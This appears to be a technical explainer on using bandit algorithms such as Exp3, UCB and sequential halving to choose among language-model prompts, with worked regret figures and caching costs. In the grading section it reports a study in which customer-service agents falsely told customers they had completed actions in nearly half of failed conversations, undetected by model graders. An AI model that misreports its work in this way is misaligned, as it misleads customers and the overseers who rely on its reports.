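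If the path's values were independent from round to round, the learner could stay with each arm for a while, average the results and find the best one with only K − 1 switches. If each value added a random step to the one before, the path would wander out of the range from 0 to 1. Dekel and colleagues instead add each step to the value from an earlier round, whose number they get by changing the last 1 in the current round's binary number to 0. Round 180, for example, builds on round 176. In a run of 10,000 rounds, no value is then the sum of more than 14 steps, and no switch gives the learner more than 14 comparisons between arms. Cesa-Bianchi, Dekel and Shamir (2013), in *Online Learning with Switching Costs and Other Adaptive Adversaries*, had earlier proved the T^(2/3) rate only for losses that could grow to the order of √T.

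The exact lower bound on regret is K^(1/3) · T^(2/3) / (100 log₂ T), which is 0.7 of a request in the running example of 10,000 requests and 10 requests at a million. It establishes how regret grows over very long runs, but it is too small to rule out a method with regret far below 2,830 in the running example. The construction also works when every loss is 0 or 1.

A related result shows that for every algorithm with ordinary regret of order √T, including Exp3, some reward table makes it change arms T times, up to logarithmic factors. If each change subtracts 1 from the reward, the algorithm's regret is then almost proportional to T. Arora, Dekel and Tewari had asked whether plain Exp3 might have low policy regret without batches, and this result largely rules that out.

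Seeing every arm's result (full information) helps with switching costs, because two earlier algorithms that seldom change arms then have regret of order √T even when each change costs 1. But Feng and Loh (2018) found in *Online learning with graph-structured feedback against adaptive adversaries* that this advantage disappears for other environments with memory 1. In their construction, each round's loss is the switching cost plus the loss of the arm chosen one round earlier. Seeing every arm's loss in a round then reveals only how good the previous choice was, and regret is at least of order T^(2/3), up to a logarithm, even with full information. A company that pays for eight answers to every request can therefore lose the benefit if a prompt's effects show up only on the next request.

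### Reactions that are fixed or small

The T^(2/3) limit applies when the table can change arbitrarily as well as react to earlier choices. If the reaction follows a rule that never changes, the learner can use longer batches. Suppose each prompt has a fixed success rate once the notes from the previous prompt are gone. Testing each of the eight prompts for 500 requests then requires seven switches, plus a final one to the winner, so old notes affect at most eight requests.

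Nguyen-Tang and Arora study policy regret against an opponent who sees the learner's recent policies and adapts to them (*Learning in Markov Games with Adaptive Adversaries*, 2024). If the opponent's memory is unlimited, policy regret is again proportional to T. They obtain regret of order √T when the opponent's memory is limited, the opponent's rule for reacting stays the same, and similar policies provoke similar reactions.

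*Minimax-Optimal Policy Regret in Partially Observable Markov Games* (Arora, 2026) extends the √T rate to games in which neither side sees the full situation, again assuming that the opponent follows a fixed rule, has limited memory and reacts smoothly. The algorithm keeps one policy for a long stretch, but ends the stretch early if the data contradict the model it used to choose that policy. The maximum length doubles with each new stretch. Because the algorithm changes policy so rarely, the rounds that the opponent needs to adjust add only a term of order m ln T to the regret.

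*Learning Safely Without Knowing the World* (2026) instead limits the size of the reaction. Rewards may depend on the entire history, as long as the total effect of that dependence stays within order √T, which is about 100 requests in the running example. This condition can exclude switching costs, since a single change of arm can raise the loss by a large amount at once.

### Two learners facing each other

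In a repeated game, each player's environment consists of the other players, who may also be learning. If two players each use an algorithm with low ordinary regret, the frequencies of their pairs of moves approach the set of *coarse correlated equilibria*. *Faster Rates for No-Regret Learning in General Games via Cautious Optimism* (2025) defines an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium as a probability distribution over combined moves in which no player could gain more than ε on average by always playing one fixed move while the others kept to the distribution. A player whose regret over T rounds is R could have gained at most R/T per round this way, so low regret means a small ε.

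Farina points out that a bound on pseudo-regret is in general too weak to guarantee convergence to equilibrium. Stronger notions of regret lead to narrower sets of outcomes. *Swap regret* compares the learner with versions of itself that apply a fixed replacement rule to all the arms at once, for example choosing P2 wherever the learner chose P1 and P5 wherever it chose P3. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that low swap regret leads to correlated equilibrium, a more demanding condition.

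An equilibrium of this kind can be bad for everyone. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Defecting gives a player more whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the version used in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games* (Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues, 2026), mutual defection gives each player 0.2 per round. Mutual defection is the only coarse correlated equilibrium, so two players with low ordinary regret end up defecting.

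Tit-for-tat, which starts by cooperating and then copies the opponent's last move, does better. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate throughout and earn 0.6 each per round, or 6,000 over 10,000 rounds. Each player's ordinary regret is proportional to T, because defecting would have earned more in every round if the opponent's moves had stayed the same. But a tit-for-tat opponent would have responded to constant defection by defecting from round 2 onward, and the defector would have earned only about 2,000. The policy regret of cooperating, compared with always defecting, is therefore about −4,000.

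Arora, Dinitz and colleagues (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, proved that in some environments no learner can have both low policy regret and low ordinary regret. Low policy regret therefore does not imply low ordinary regret. The simplest form of their construction has two arms, P1 and P2. If the learner played P1 in the last two rounds, P1 gives a reward of 1/2 and P2 gives 1. Otherwise both give 0.

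| Sequence of choices | Total over 10,000 rounds | Ordinary regret | Policy regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| P1 always | about 5,000 | about 5,000 | 0 |
| P1, P1, P2, repeated | about 3,333 | about 0 | about 1,667 |
| P2 always | 0 | 0 | about 5,000 |

The conflict shown by the table's three sequences holds for any sequence of choices. Suppose a learner receives the reward of 1/2 in n rounds. P2 would have given 1/2 more in each of them, so the ordinary regret is n/2. Each reward of 1 comes from playing P2 and is followed by two rounds with no reward, so the learner averages at most 1/3 over the remaining T − n rounds. Apart from a few rounds at the ends, its total reward is at most n/2 + (T − n)/3, and its policy regret is at least (T − n)/6. If n is small, the ordinary regret is small, but the policy regret is at least about T/6.

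Arora, Dinitz and colleagues argue that such environments are unlikely when the opponent has its own goal. If both players use *stable* algorithms, meaning that each algorithm's probabilities hardly change when the opponent's last m moves are changed, then low ordinary regret implies low policy regret. Exp3 is stable. For a constant m, the extra policy regret is of order √T.

This result uses a limited version of policy regret, which counts only the opponent's reaction to the learner's last m moves. An Exp3 player's probabilities depend on the whole history, so repeating a different move from round 1 could have led the opponent to play very differently, which this measure misses. Two Exp3 players who settle on mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma therefore have low policy regret in this limited sense, since a few rounds of cooperation would barely change the other's play.

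The same paper uses the term *policy equilibria* for the outcomes that players with low policy regret can reach. These include every coarse correlated equilibrium and some other outcomes. Low policy regret therefore permits more kinds of long-run behaviour than low ordinary regret, including some in which a player passes up a gain because the opponent would respond.

Liu and colleagues object that this version of policy regret still compares the learner only with constant moves, and that its guarantee holds only if opponents barely react to recent play. Their measure also allows comparison strategies that react to the history, such as tit-for-tat. In the worst case, regret against such a strategy is proportional to T. They prove that a sublinear bound requires limits on how much both sides' strategies depend on the past and on how fast the comparison strategy may change. They also tested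 algorithms for this measure on the stag hunt, a game in which two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone. Minimising the new measure could lead the players to cooperate more and earn higher rewards.

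## Checking whether a prompt-selection problem meets the conditions

Exp3's regret bound of √(2TK ln K) holds only if the problem meets seven conditions. A prompt-selection problem can violate any of them, and the program will still run and update its probabilities without reporting an error.

### The list of prompts is finite and fixed

The proof starts with K equal weights and ends with the weight of the best arm, which depends on that arm's estimated loss in every round. A prompt written at request 6,000 has no loss estimates for earlier rounds.

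Automatic prompt optimisers keep writing new prompts, usually by asking a language model to improve on those that have scored well. Some methods for refining a model's output work similarly. *Progressive Content Refinement with Decaying Reward Joint LinUCB* (2026) describes REx, which repairs computer programs and treats each new program as another arm.

Suppose the company adds a ninth prompt after request 6,000 and starts its estimated total loss at 0. The best of the old prompts, which resolves 70% of requests, has a total of about 1,800 by then. With η = 0.0072, the new prompt is more than 400,000 times as likely as that one to get the next request. If the new prompt resolves only 60%, its total grows by 0.4 per request and is still below 1,800 at the end of the run. It gets nearly all of the last 4,000 requests, and the company loses about 390 resolutions.

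Storing the exact prompt text with each request makes changes to the set of prompts easy to find. Editing an existing prompt does less harm than adding a new one. Rewards may change in any way between rounds, so if someone corrects P3 halfway through, the regret bound still holds with the old and new versions treated as one arm. But if an optimiser rewrites P3 in response to its failures, later rewards depend on the learner's earlier choices.

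The simplest fix is to write all the candidates before the run, as Kong and colleagues do in their system for choosing among prompts. With 32 prompts instead of 8, the regret bound over 10,000 requests rises from 577 to 1,489. Another fix is to start a new run whenever the list changes. Four runs of 2,500 requests with 8 prompts each have bounds totaling 1,154, and each run's regret is measured against the best prompt on its own list. A company could also make the arms a fixed set of instructions for writing prompts, but the value of such an instruction depends on the prompts already written.

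*ParetoBandit* (Taberner-Miller, 2026) gives up the formal bound instead. The system sends each request to one of several language models and lets the operator add a model during the run. It tries the new model on a set number of requests, then chooses among all the models. In tests, a new model took about 142 requests to become established.

A short list reduces regret but can make the results worse. Kim, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should Learning Live?*, had a learner choose among ready-made combinations of prompts and adapters, which are small sets of extra model weights. On Spider, a test of turning questions into database queries, a learner with 6 options had lower regret against its own list than one with 24, but it failed more often because its list lacked the stronger combinations.

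### The score is bounded and measures what the company wants

The proof requires every loss to be between 0 and 1, because it replaces the sum of the squared losses with K, which is valid only if no loss exceeds 1, and uses an inequality that can fail for negative losses. Handling time and cost in dollars have no natural maximum, so the company has to set one. It could cap handling time at 30 minutes and divide by 30, but then an hour-long conversation counts the same as a half-hour one. Passing Exp3 a loss on a scale of 0 to 100 has the same effect as setting the learning rate 100 times too high, and at that rate the bound exceeds the number of requests.

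The regret guarantee covers only the recorded score, which can be bounded and still be wrong. *ShellBench* (2026) tests agents on 100 everyday tasks and uses a language model to grade 90 of them against short true-or-false criteria. Human annotators regraded a sample of 278 criteria without seeing the model's verdicts and agreed with it on 250 (89.9%). The model passed 12 of the 76 criteria that the annotators marked as failed, and failed 16 of the 202 that they marked as passed.

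If a grader makes these errors equally often for every prompt, it still ranks the prompts correctly but shrinks the gaps between their scores. A prompt that really resolves 70% of requests scores about 69%, and one that resolves 60% scores about 62%, so the bound of 577 on the recorded scores allows a loss of about 756 real resolutions.

The larger danger is a grader whose errors depend on the prompt. Li (2026), in *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, compared two customer-service agents on τ-bench, a set of simulated conversations where success is determined by checking the database. On retail tasks, an agent using Claude 3.5 Sonnet succeeded 71.1% of the time and one using GPT-4o 62.0%. When GPT-6 Sol was the grader, it rated the GPT-4o agent 17.8 points above the Claude agent. Three other graders ranked the two correctly but exaggerated the gap.

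A learner using GPT-6 Sol's verdicts would settle on the GPT-4o agent. Its regret on the recorded scores would be low, but it would lose about 900 of every 10,000 retail requests. One cause of this choice was a rule in the agents' instructions against calling a tool and replying to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent broke this rule in every conversation, but the database check did not test for it. GPT-6 Sol cited the rule in 31.7% of its rejections of successful conversations by the Claude agent, and never when it rejected a successful conversation by the GPT-4o agent. Agents running different prompts can also differ in habits like this.

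Failed solutions from stronger agents can also look more like successes. Li examined 35 coding agents on the same 250 software problems and found that three graders wrongly accepted failed solutions more often when the agent was more capable. The rate of wrong acceptance was 21 to 26 percentage points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half.

Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, found that customer service agents falsely told the customer they had completed an action in 47% of failed retail conversations and 45% of failed airline conversations. No combination of five grader models and five sets of instructions distinguished these conversations from real successes with an AUROC above 0.65, even when the grader also had the full task specification. AUROC is the chance that a grader rates a random false success as more suspicious than a random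 real one, so 0.5 is guessing. Graders gave higher scores to conversations with confident closing phrases, whatever the outcome. Li tested the same idea on code by showing graders the agent's final message along with its solution, and found no increase in wrong acceptances. The effect may therefore be specific to conversations, where the grader has little other evidence.

The best fix is to check the result itself, such as whether the refund exists in the payment system. Where only a model can grade, the company should regularly take a random sample of requests, answer each with both leading prompts, and have people score both answers. In Li's simulations on the coding data, 80 such pairs measured the gap to within about 7 points either way, and adding the grader's verdicts narrowed this range by only 5%. Reusing the grader's error rates from an earlier agent raised the average error in the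 measured gap from 3.8 to 19.5 points, so the company has to measure the grader's errors separately for each prompt.

### Every choice gets its own score in time

Exp3 needs a score for the chosen prompt after each round, because it divides the observed loss by the probability of drawing that prompt. Wei, Pal and colleagues (2026), in *Online Learning with LLM Experts from Limited Feedback*, point out that users generally don't evaluate a model's responses, and that hiring people or running a stronger model to do it is expensive.

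If a prompt's customers rarely reply, recording each missing score as a loss of 0 makes the prompt look nearly perfect, while recording it as a loss of 1 makes the prompt look bad. Leaving those rounds out is also unsafe if unhappy customers reply more often than satisfied ones. A difference between prompts in the share of scored requests, such as 40% for P1 and 25% for P2, is a warning sign.

A company that can't score every request should score a random sample. If a program picks 10% of requests at random, Exp3 can keep its loss estimates right on average by dividing each observed loss by 0.1 as well as by the probability of choosing that prompt. This makes the noise term in the proof ten times as large, so the bound rises by a factor of √10, from 577 to 1,824. Wei and colleagues found the same scaling when the learner can read each request and the reward rule is fixed. With scores for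 m of T rounds, their regret grows as T√(K/m), ignoring logarithms and a factor that depends on how they represent the requests.

Late scores are a problem because the proof assumes the learner has the results of all earlier rounds. If a score arrives at most 8 requests late, the company can run nine copies of Exp3 in rotation, so that each copy has its last score before its next turn. The bound rises by a factor of √9, to 1,730. If 1,000 requests are always waiting for scores, the same method gives a bound of over 18,000, which is useless for a run of 10,000 requests. A single copy that updates whenever a score arrives learns from more data than each of the rotating copies, but the earlier proof doesn't cover it. Taberner-Miller's system works this way, and stores the information it had about each request when it made the choice, so that a rating that arrives hours later can still update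 the estimates.

A faster score, such as a database check at the end of the conversation, shortens the wait. The company should then compare it with the slower score, such as whether the customer reopened the ticket within a week.

Each score also has to be attributable to one choice of prompt. If the program draws a new prompt for every message, several prompts may handle parts of the same conversation, and a single "resolved" at the end doesn't show which of them led to that result.

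### One choice does not change later rewards

As the previous section showed, a low regret bound means little if the learner's choices change later rows of the table. This happens in prompt selection in three common ways.

Conversation history is the most direct way for an earlier choice of prompt to affect later results. If P8 asks a customer for the wrong document in the first message, the customer is still confused when P1 is used for the second. Kim and colleagues studied this on SParC, a version of Spider in which each question builds on earlier ones and the model sees the queries it wrote before. Changing the prompt or adapter partway through didn't always hurt. A learner that drew a new combination for every turn did slightly better than one that rarely changed, though the difference was too small to establish that frequent changes help.

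The fix is to treat each conversation as one round. The program draws a prompt at the start, keeps it to the end, and records one score. This leaves fewer rounds, so Exp3's regret bound is a larger share of them. If 10,000 messages form 2,000 conversations, the bound is 258 conversations, or 12.9% of them, compared with 5.8% if each message could be a round.

Agent memory carries effects from one conversation to the next. Giving each prompt its own notes file stops P8 from spoiling P1's notes, but a prompt that the learner rarely uses will have few notes, so its reward still depends on past choices. The company can avoid this by freezing the memory for the whole run or resetting it before each conversation. If old notes disappear after a known number of requests, using each prompt for a batch of requests also works, with the drawback described in the previous section. Kim and colleagues caution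 that past effects have to disappear from the whole system, including the way it selects tasks and evaluates answers.

User trust is harder to reset. A customer who received a wrong answer may come back annoyed or not at all. Drawing a prompt once per customer and using it for all of that customer's conversations keeps these effects within a single round. It doesn't help with effects that spread between customers, such as a bad public review.

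The company can use the log to check whether earlier choices matter. Because the program chose prompts at random, the company can look at returning customers served by P1 this time and compare those who had P1 last time with those who had P8. The comparison should cover a period in which the probabilities barely moved. With about 960 conversations in each group, the company would have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 70% to 64% at the 5% significance level. Smaller effects are easy to miss.

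### Switching is cheap

Exp3's bound leaves out the price of changing prompts, and at the start of the run seven out of eight draws change the prompt.

With language models, the price comes mainly from *prompt caching*. A provider stores the results of processing the beginning of a request and charges much less when a later request begins with the same text. Providers charge by the token, which is a word or part of a word. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* page lists $8 per million input tokens and $0.20 per million tokens read from the cache. Anthropic charges 1.25 times the input price to store text in the cache for 5 minutes, or twice the input price for an hour. A 10,000-token system prompt on this model therefore costs $0.10 to store for 5 minutes and $0.002 to reuse.

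Switching to P2 for one customer doesn't erase P1 from the cache. According to OpenAI's documentation, a changed request need not discard existing entries, and a later request with the old text can still use them. The cost of exploring therefore depends on whether each prompt is requested often enough to stay in the cache. The table below shows the cost of processing the 10,000-token system prompt on Fable 5.2 over the whole run of 10,000 requests, assuming 1,000 single-message conversations a day at random times.

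| Cache duration | All requests use one prompt | Requests split evenly among 8 prompts |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | $50 | $655 |
| 1 hour | $20 | $29 |

Each of eight equally used prompts gets a request about every 11.5 minutes, so its entry in the 5-minute cache has usually expired by the next request. Using the 1-hour cache reduces the extra cost of exploration from about $600 to $9. OpenAI's recent models keep cached text for at least 30 minutes, or 12 hours at a higher price. They don't cache text shorter than 1,024 tokens, so changing a short system prompt at the start of a conversation adds no caching cost.

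Switching prompts in the middle of a conversation costs far more. According to Anthropic's *Prompt caching*, the cache covers the tools, the system prompt and the messages, in that order, so changing the system prompt makes the model process all the messages again. For a 100,000-token conversation on Fable 5.2, reading the history from the cache costs $0.02, while storing it again costs $1.00. If a resolved request is worth $5 to the company, one such switch costs a fifth of that. The reprocessing appears as a drop in the share of cached tokens on the provider's usage report.

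A company can avoid this by keeping the same prompt for the whole conversation, or by placing the variable part after the history. Anthropic's *Lessons from building Claude Code* describes adding updated information to the next message instead of editing the system prompt. From GPT-6.2 onwards, OpenAI's models place top-level instructions after the conversation, so these can change each turn without affecting the cached part. The customer pays the full input price for those instructions each time. Instructions placed after the conversation may also work differently from a system prompt at the start, so a company should test the two placements as separate arms.

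### The choice may be random for real users

The program must draw prompts at random, with the probabilities it records, because a deterministic learner can lose nearly every round and importance weighting divides by the probability of each draw. Some customers will therefore receive an answer from a prompt that looks worse. This is acceptable when the prompts differ only in wording. It is harder to defend if customers can get refunds under one prompt but not another, or if two people at the same client company compare their answers and find different rules.

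A company can keep the policies identical across prompts and vary only the style, order and level of detail. It should remove any prompt that it wouldn't use for every customer in the run. Drawing one prompt per client company stops colleagues from receiving different treatment, though it makes the number of rounds equal to the number of clients.

Other software or a manager's rule can change which prompt handles a request without anyone noticing. A fallback rule may replace a slow prompt with the default, or a manager may require P1 for important accounts. Exp3 then divides by the wrong probability. The log is enough to check for this. If the probabilities the program gave to P3 over a week add up to 400, P3 should have handled about 400 requests, with a standard deviation of at most 20. If it handled 330, some requests drawn for P3 went to other prompts.

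If the company must treat important accounts differently, it should leave them out of the run. The guarantee then covers only the remaining customers. If the company can't randomise at all, it can test prompts on saved requests instead of live customers.

### There are enough rounds

Dividing the bound by T gives the average regret per round, √(2K ln K / T). To bring this down to ε, the number of rounds has to be at least

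T = 2K ln K / ε².

Kim and colleagues arrive at the same bound when the learner can change its choice every round and nothing carries over from earlier rounds.

| Average regret per round | 2 prompts | 8 prompts | 32 prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 277 | 3,327 | 22,181 |
| 0.05 | 1,109 | 13,308 | 88,723 |
| 0.02 | 6,931 | 83,178 | 554,518 |

Halving the per-round regret takes four times as many rounds. These figures are for regret averaged over many runs. With 8 prompts, the Exp3-IX bound guarantees with 95% probability that a single run's regret is below 0.05 per round after about 190,000 rounds.

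Whether an average regret of 0.05 is small depends on how much the prompts differ. Suppose one prompt is 4 percentage points better than the other seven. Choosing a prompt at random and keeping it would lose 350 resolutions on average over 10,000 requests, which is less than the 577 that Exp3's bound allows.

A preliminary test that cuts 8 prompts to 2 reduces the number of rounds needed by a factor of 12, but a removed prompt can't return if it later improves. If the company can use Hedge, which needs an answer from all 8 prompts for every request, it can reach an average regret of 0.05 with only 416 requests and 3,328 answers.

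### A checklist for three cases

The support assistant has 10,000 conversations with 4,000 customers. A coding agent works on one large program and chooses among 8 sets of instructions at each of 300 steps. A company uses an optimiser to write prompts, tests them on 500 saved requests, and releases one.

| Condition | Support assistant | Agent on one long task | Prompt tuned before release |
|---|---|---|---|
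| Fixed list | Yes, if nobody adds prompts during the run | Yes | No, the optimiser adds prompts |
| Bounded, accurate score | Yes, with a database check or regular audits | Doubtful, since passing a test at one step may not help the final program | Yes, with audits of the grader |
| A score for each choice | Yes, if a program scores a random sample as conversations end | No, 300 choices share one final result | Yes |
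| No effect on later rewards | Mostly, with one prompt per customer and frozen memory | No, each step changes the code | Yes, if each test starts afresh |
| Cheap switching | Yes, between conversations | No, if each switch reprocesses a long history | Yes |
| Random choice allowed | Yes, with the same policies in every prompt | Yes | Yes, no customer sees the answers |
| Enough rounds | No with 8 prompts, yes with 2 | No | Yes, if every prompt answers all 500 requests |

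The support assistant can meet most of the conditions, but doing so leaves fewer rounds to learn from. Drawing one prompt per customer gives 4,000 rounds instead of 10,000. If the company can score only a random half of those, the bound on average regret for 8 prompts is 0.129. That is more than the average loss of 0.0875 per round from picking prompts at random in the example with one prompt at 70% and seven at 60%. With 2 prompts, the bound falls to 0.037. Each round's score is the average over that customer's conversations, so the guarantee gives every customer equal weight, however often they write.

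For the coding agent, the bound would be 0.33 per step even if the other conditions held. They don't, because the agent has to work on the code it wrote under the previous set of instructions. The company could instead choose one set of instructions for each whole task, but with 8 sets it would take 13,308 tasks to bring the bound on average regret down to 0.05.

For the prompt tuned before release, the company can meet every condition by freezing the optimiser's list before the final test. With 8 prompts on the list, Hedge's bound on average regret over the 500 requests is 0.046. But the bound limits losses during the test, when poor answers do no harm because no customer is waiting for them. The company needs to know how good the released prompt will be.

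## Choosing another formulation when a condition fails

A problem that fails one of the seven conditions may still fit another formulation, with its own algorithm and its own guarantee.

### Only the released prompt matters

*Best-arm identification* is the problem of using a test budget to name the best arm, with no penalty for poor choices during the test. *Pure Exploration in Finitely–Armed and Continuous–Armed Bandits* (Bubeck, Munos and Stoltz, 2008) contrasts two kinds of trial. In a trial for a severe disease, regret during the trial matters because patients who receive a bad treatment suffer. A cosmetics company comparing formulas for a cream only needs the formula it sells to be good. The paper measures the outcome by *simple regret*, the success rate of the best arm minus that of the arm the learner names at the end.

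Low ordinary regret gives some protection against a poor final choice. If the learner picks its final prompt at random, in proportion to the test calls each prompt received, its expected simple regret equals its average regret per round. For Exp3 with 8 prompts and 800 test calls, the bound on that average is 0.204, which is too large to be useful when the prompts differ by 10 percentage points.

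In long tests, the learners with the lowest ordinary regret are poor at naming the best arm. Bubeck and colleagues prove that, with at least three arms that have different success rates, the smaller a learner's guaranteed regret, the larger its simple regret must be for some ordering of the arms. If regret grows like ln T, simple regret can't shrink faster than some power of 1/T, whereas testing every arm equally often makes it shrink exponentially. This happens because the best prompt may fail on its first trials by bad luck, and a learner with logarithmic regret gives a poor-looking prompt only about ln T trials. The chance that the bad luck lasts through all of them is about e^(−c ln T), or T^(−c), for some constant c. Bubeck and colleagues also found that UCB-type methods can still beat equal testing when the number of trials is small or moderate.

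*Almost Optimal Exploration in Multi-Armed Bandits* (Karnin, Koren and Somekh, 2013) introduces sequential halving, which splits the budget into equal phases and drops the worse half of the remaining prompts after each one. With 8 prompts and 800 test calls, there are three phases of about 266 calls.

| Phase | Prompts still in the test | Calls per prompt | Calls in the phase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 33 | 264 |
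| 2 | 4 | 66 | 264 |
| 3 | 2 | 133 | 266 |

How much sequential halving helps depends on the prompts. Suppose one prompt resolves 70% of requests, another 60% and the other six 40%. Equal testing with 100 calls per prompt picks the wrong one about 7% of the time. Sequential halving does so about 4% of the time, or about 1% if the last comparison also counts the results from the first two phases. If all seven worse prompts resolve 60%, the early phases can't separate them from the best one. Sequential halving then picks the wrong prompt more than 20% of the time, which is little better than the roughly 26% for equal testing with ties broken at random.

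Close competitors make the best arm harder to identify. *Best Arm Identification with Fixed Budget* (2023) analyses successive rejects, a similar method that drops one arm at a time. In long tests its chance of error falls at least as fast as exp(−T/(H ln K)), where H is the largest value of k/Δ(k)² and Δ(k) is the gap between the best arm and the k-th best. With seven prompts 0.1 behind the best, H is 8/0.1² = 800, so about 1,660 extra calls are enough to divide the chance of error by e (about 2.7). With one prompt 0.1 behind and six 0.3 behind, H is 200 and about 420 extra calls are enough. *An Algorithm for Fixed Budget Best Arm Identification with Combinatorial Exploration* (2025) reports that Carpentier and Locatelli disproved the long-held assumption that some method could do without the factor ln K. *Revisiting Simple Regret* (2022) shows that sequential halving also has the best possible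 order of worst-case simple regret.

*Efficient Prompt Optimization Through the Lens of Best Arm Identification* (Shi, Yang and colleagues, 2024) applied these methods to prompts in a framework called TRIPLE. Prompt optimisers at the time either tested every candidate on all the examples or used UCB. Shi and colleagues argued that UCB is a poor fit because it maximises the total score during the test, while the operator cares only about how good the final prompt is.

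The experiments covered 12 tasks, with 30 candidate prompts and 150 calls per task. On both GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, the prompts that sequential halving chose were on average 15% more accurate than those chosen by equal testing, and 5% to 6% more accurate than those chosen by UCB. UCB's lead over equal testing fits the earlier finding about small budgets. The advantage over equal testing shrank as the budget grew, and at 30 calls per prompt all the methods did about equally well. The gaps between those prompts must have been large, since 30 calls can't reliably separate a prompt with 70% accuracy from one with 60%.

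Shi and colleagues also tested 150 prompts with only 100 calls, too few to try each prompt once. They grouped the prompts using embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place similar texts close together. Their method looks for the best group, then for the best prompt within it. On GPT-3.5 its choices were 38% more accurate than those of NeuralUCB, a UCB method that predicts scores from the same embeddings.

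A company may also want the best prompt among those that meet a second requirement, such as following the refund policy in 95% of conversations. *Efficient Multi-Objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-Exploration Bandits* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2026) extends elimination to this case. After each round, the method ranks the prompts that seem to meet the requirement by their main score, places the rest below them with the nearest misses first, and drops the bottom of the list.

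The chance of error now depends on a different gap. For each competing prompt x, Li and colleagues define it as

Δ(x) = min{ max(τ − μ₂(x), μ₁(x*) − μ₁(x)), μ₂(x*) − τ },

where μ₁ is the main score, μ₂ is the second score, τ is its required level and x* is the best prompt that meets the requirement. The last term is the margin by which x* itself passes. If it follows the refund policy in 96% of conversations and the requirement is 95%, no gap can exceed 0.01, however much better its main score is. The calls needed for the same bound grow with 1/Δ², so this test needs 100 times as many as one with gaps of 0.1.

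Li and colleagues tested the method on summarising news articles, with overlap with a reference summary as the main score and brevity as the requirement. They gave a score of 0 to any chosen prompt that missed the requirement by more than 10%. With 100 candidates and 10 calls each, the prompts from their methods averaged 0.143 to 0.147 on one combination of model and dataset. Equal testing averaged 0.044 because it often chose a prompt that was too wordy. A second method looks for the *Pareto set*, the prompts that no other prompt beats on one score without doing worse on another. It covered about 90% of the range of trade-offs in the true set, compared with 80% to 85% for equal testing.

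All these methods assume that success rates stay constant during the test and after release. The winning prompt's test score also tends to be too high, because the company chose that prompt for scoring well. Testing it on a few hundred new requests gives a fairer estimate.

### Success rates are stable

If the company serves customers while it learns and knows that the success rates won't change, it can aim for regret of order ln T instead of √T. UCB achieves this. For request t it uses the prompt with the largest value of

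(average reward so far) + √(α ln t / (2n)),

where n is how often it has used that prompt and α is a constant above 2. Take α = 2.1. At request 1,000, a 70% prompt with 300 uses has an index of 0.70 + 0.16 = 0.86, and a 60% prompt with 100 uses has 0.60 + 0.27 = 0.87. The worse prompt gets the request. As it collects more results, its bonus shrinks and its turns come less often.

Bubeck and Cesa-Bianchi prove that the pseudo-regret is at most

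Σ (2α ln T / Δ(i) + α/(α − 2)),

where the sum runs over the worse arms and Δ(i) is arm i's gap to the best one. With one prompt at 70% and seven at 60%, this is about 2,850 for 10,000 requests. That is useless, because always using a 60% prompt would lose only 1,000. At a million requests the bound is about 4,200, compared with Exp3's 5,768, and at ten million it is about 4,900, compared with 18,240. The logarithm therefore pays off only in long runs or when the gaps are large.

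*Thompson sampling* has a similar effect. For each prompt, the program draws a plausible success rate at random, based on the successes and failures so far, then uses the prompt with the highest draw. For rewards of 0 or 1, the draws usually come from a beta distribution with parameters (successes + 1) and (failures + 1). After 6 successes in 10 trials, the draws have a standard deviation of 14 percentage points, so the prompt often gets tried again. The standard deviation falls to 1.5 points after 600 successes in 1,000 trials. *Asymptotically Optimal Pure Exploration* (2023) lists Thompson sampling and UCB among the optimal algorithms for bandits.

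A change in the success rates can cause large losses for both methods, because they give old results the same weight as new ones. Suppose P1 has resolved 70% of a million requests and its success rate then drops to 40%, while the other prompts stay at 60%. P1's recorded average reaches 60% only after another 500,000 uses, since (700,000 + 200,000) / 1,500,000 = 0.6. UCB starts switching earlier because of the other prompts' bonuses, but it still loses more than 70,000 resolutions. The delay is proportional to the length of the history. Tsallis-INF, covered earlier, is a safer choice for an operator who suspects that the rates are stable but can't be sure.

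Stable rates also help when the list of candidates keeps growing. Li and Li (2025), in *Near-Optimal Online Deployment and Routing for Streaming LLMs*, study a service that can keep only M models live at a time while new models appear. Their algorithm, StageRoute, divides the run into J stages. At the start of each stage it picks the live models by optimistic estimates of quality and cost, and then it shares the requests among them until the next stage. Its regret, measured against the best affordable mix of the models available in each stage, is of order

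√(MJT) + NT/(MJ),

where N is the number of models that arrive. More stages bring a good newcomer into use sooner, but they raise the first term. With 4 live models, 20 arrivals and a million requests, the sum is smallest at about 290 stages and comes to about 51,000 requests, or 5%, before constants and logarithms. With the best number of stages, regret grows as T^(2/3), and Li and Li prove that no method can improve on this rate.

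### Every prompt can answer every input

Suppose a company can pay for 10,000 model calls. It can choose between Hedge, which needs the loss of every prompt in each round, and Exp3, which needs the loss of only one.

| | Hedge | Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 1,250 | 10,000 |
| Answers per input | 8 | 1 |
| Bound on total regret | 36 | 577 |
| Bound on average regret per input | 0.029 | 0.058 |
| Answers that no customer receives | 8,750 | 0 |

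For any number of prompts K, Hedge's bound on average regret is half of Exp3's. With C calls, Hedge covers C/K inputs and its bound is √(K ln K / (2C)), while Exp3's is √(2K ln K / C). Exp3's bound grows by a factor of √K because it gets only one result per input, and Hedge's grows by the same factor because it covers fewer inputs, so the two cancel. The remaining factor of 2 comes from Hoeffding's lemma, the sharper inequality in Hedge's proof.

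Wei and colleagues found a similar balance when scores are the main expense. A learner that sees one score on each of m requests has regret of order T√(K/m), as mentioned earlier. Seeing all K scores on each of those requests reduces the regret to order T/√m but requires K times as many scores, so the two orders are equal for the same total number of scores.

Hedge is therefore the better choice for a test on saved inputs, where unused answers do no harm.

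### The best prompt depends on the request

In the earlier release example, prompt A is better at billing questions and prompt B at technical ones, and using either throughout resolves 7,000 of the 10,000 requests. Sending billing questions to A and technical ones to B resolves 8,000, with 4,300 before the release and 3,700 after it. A perfectly timed switch from A to B would resolve only 7,600.

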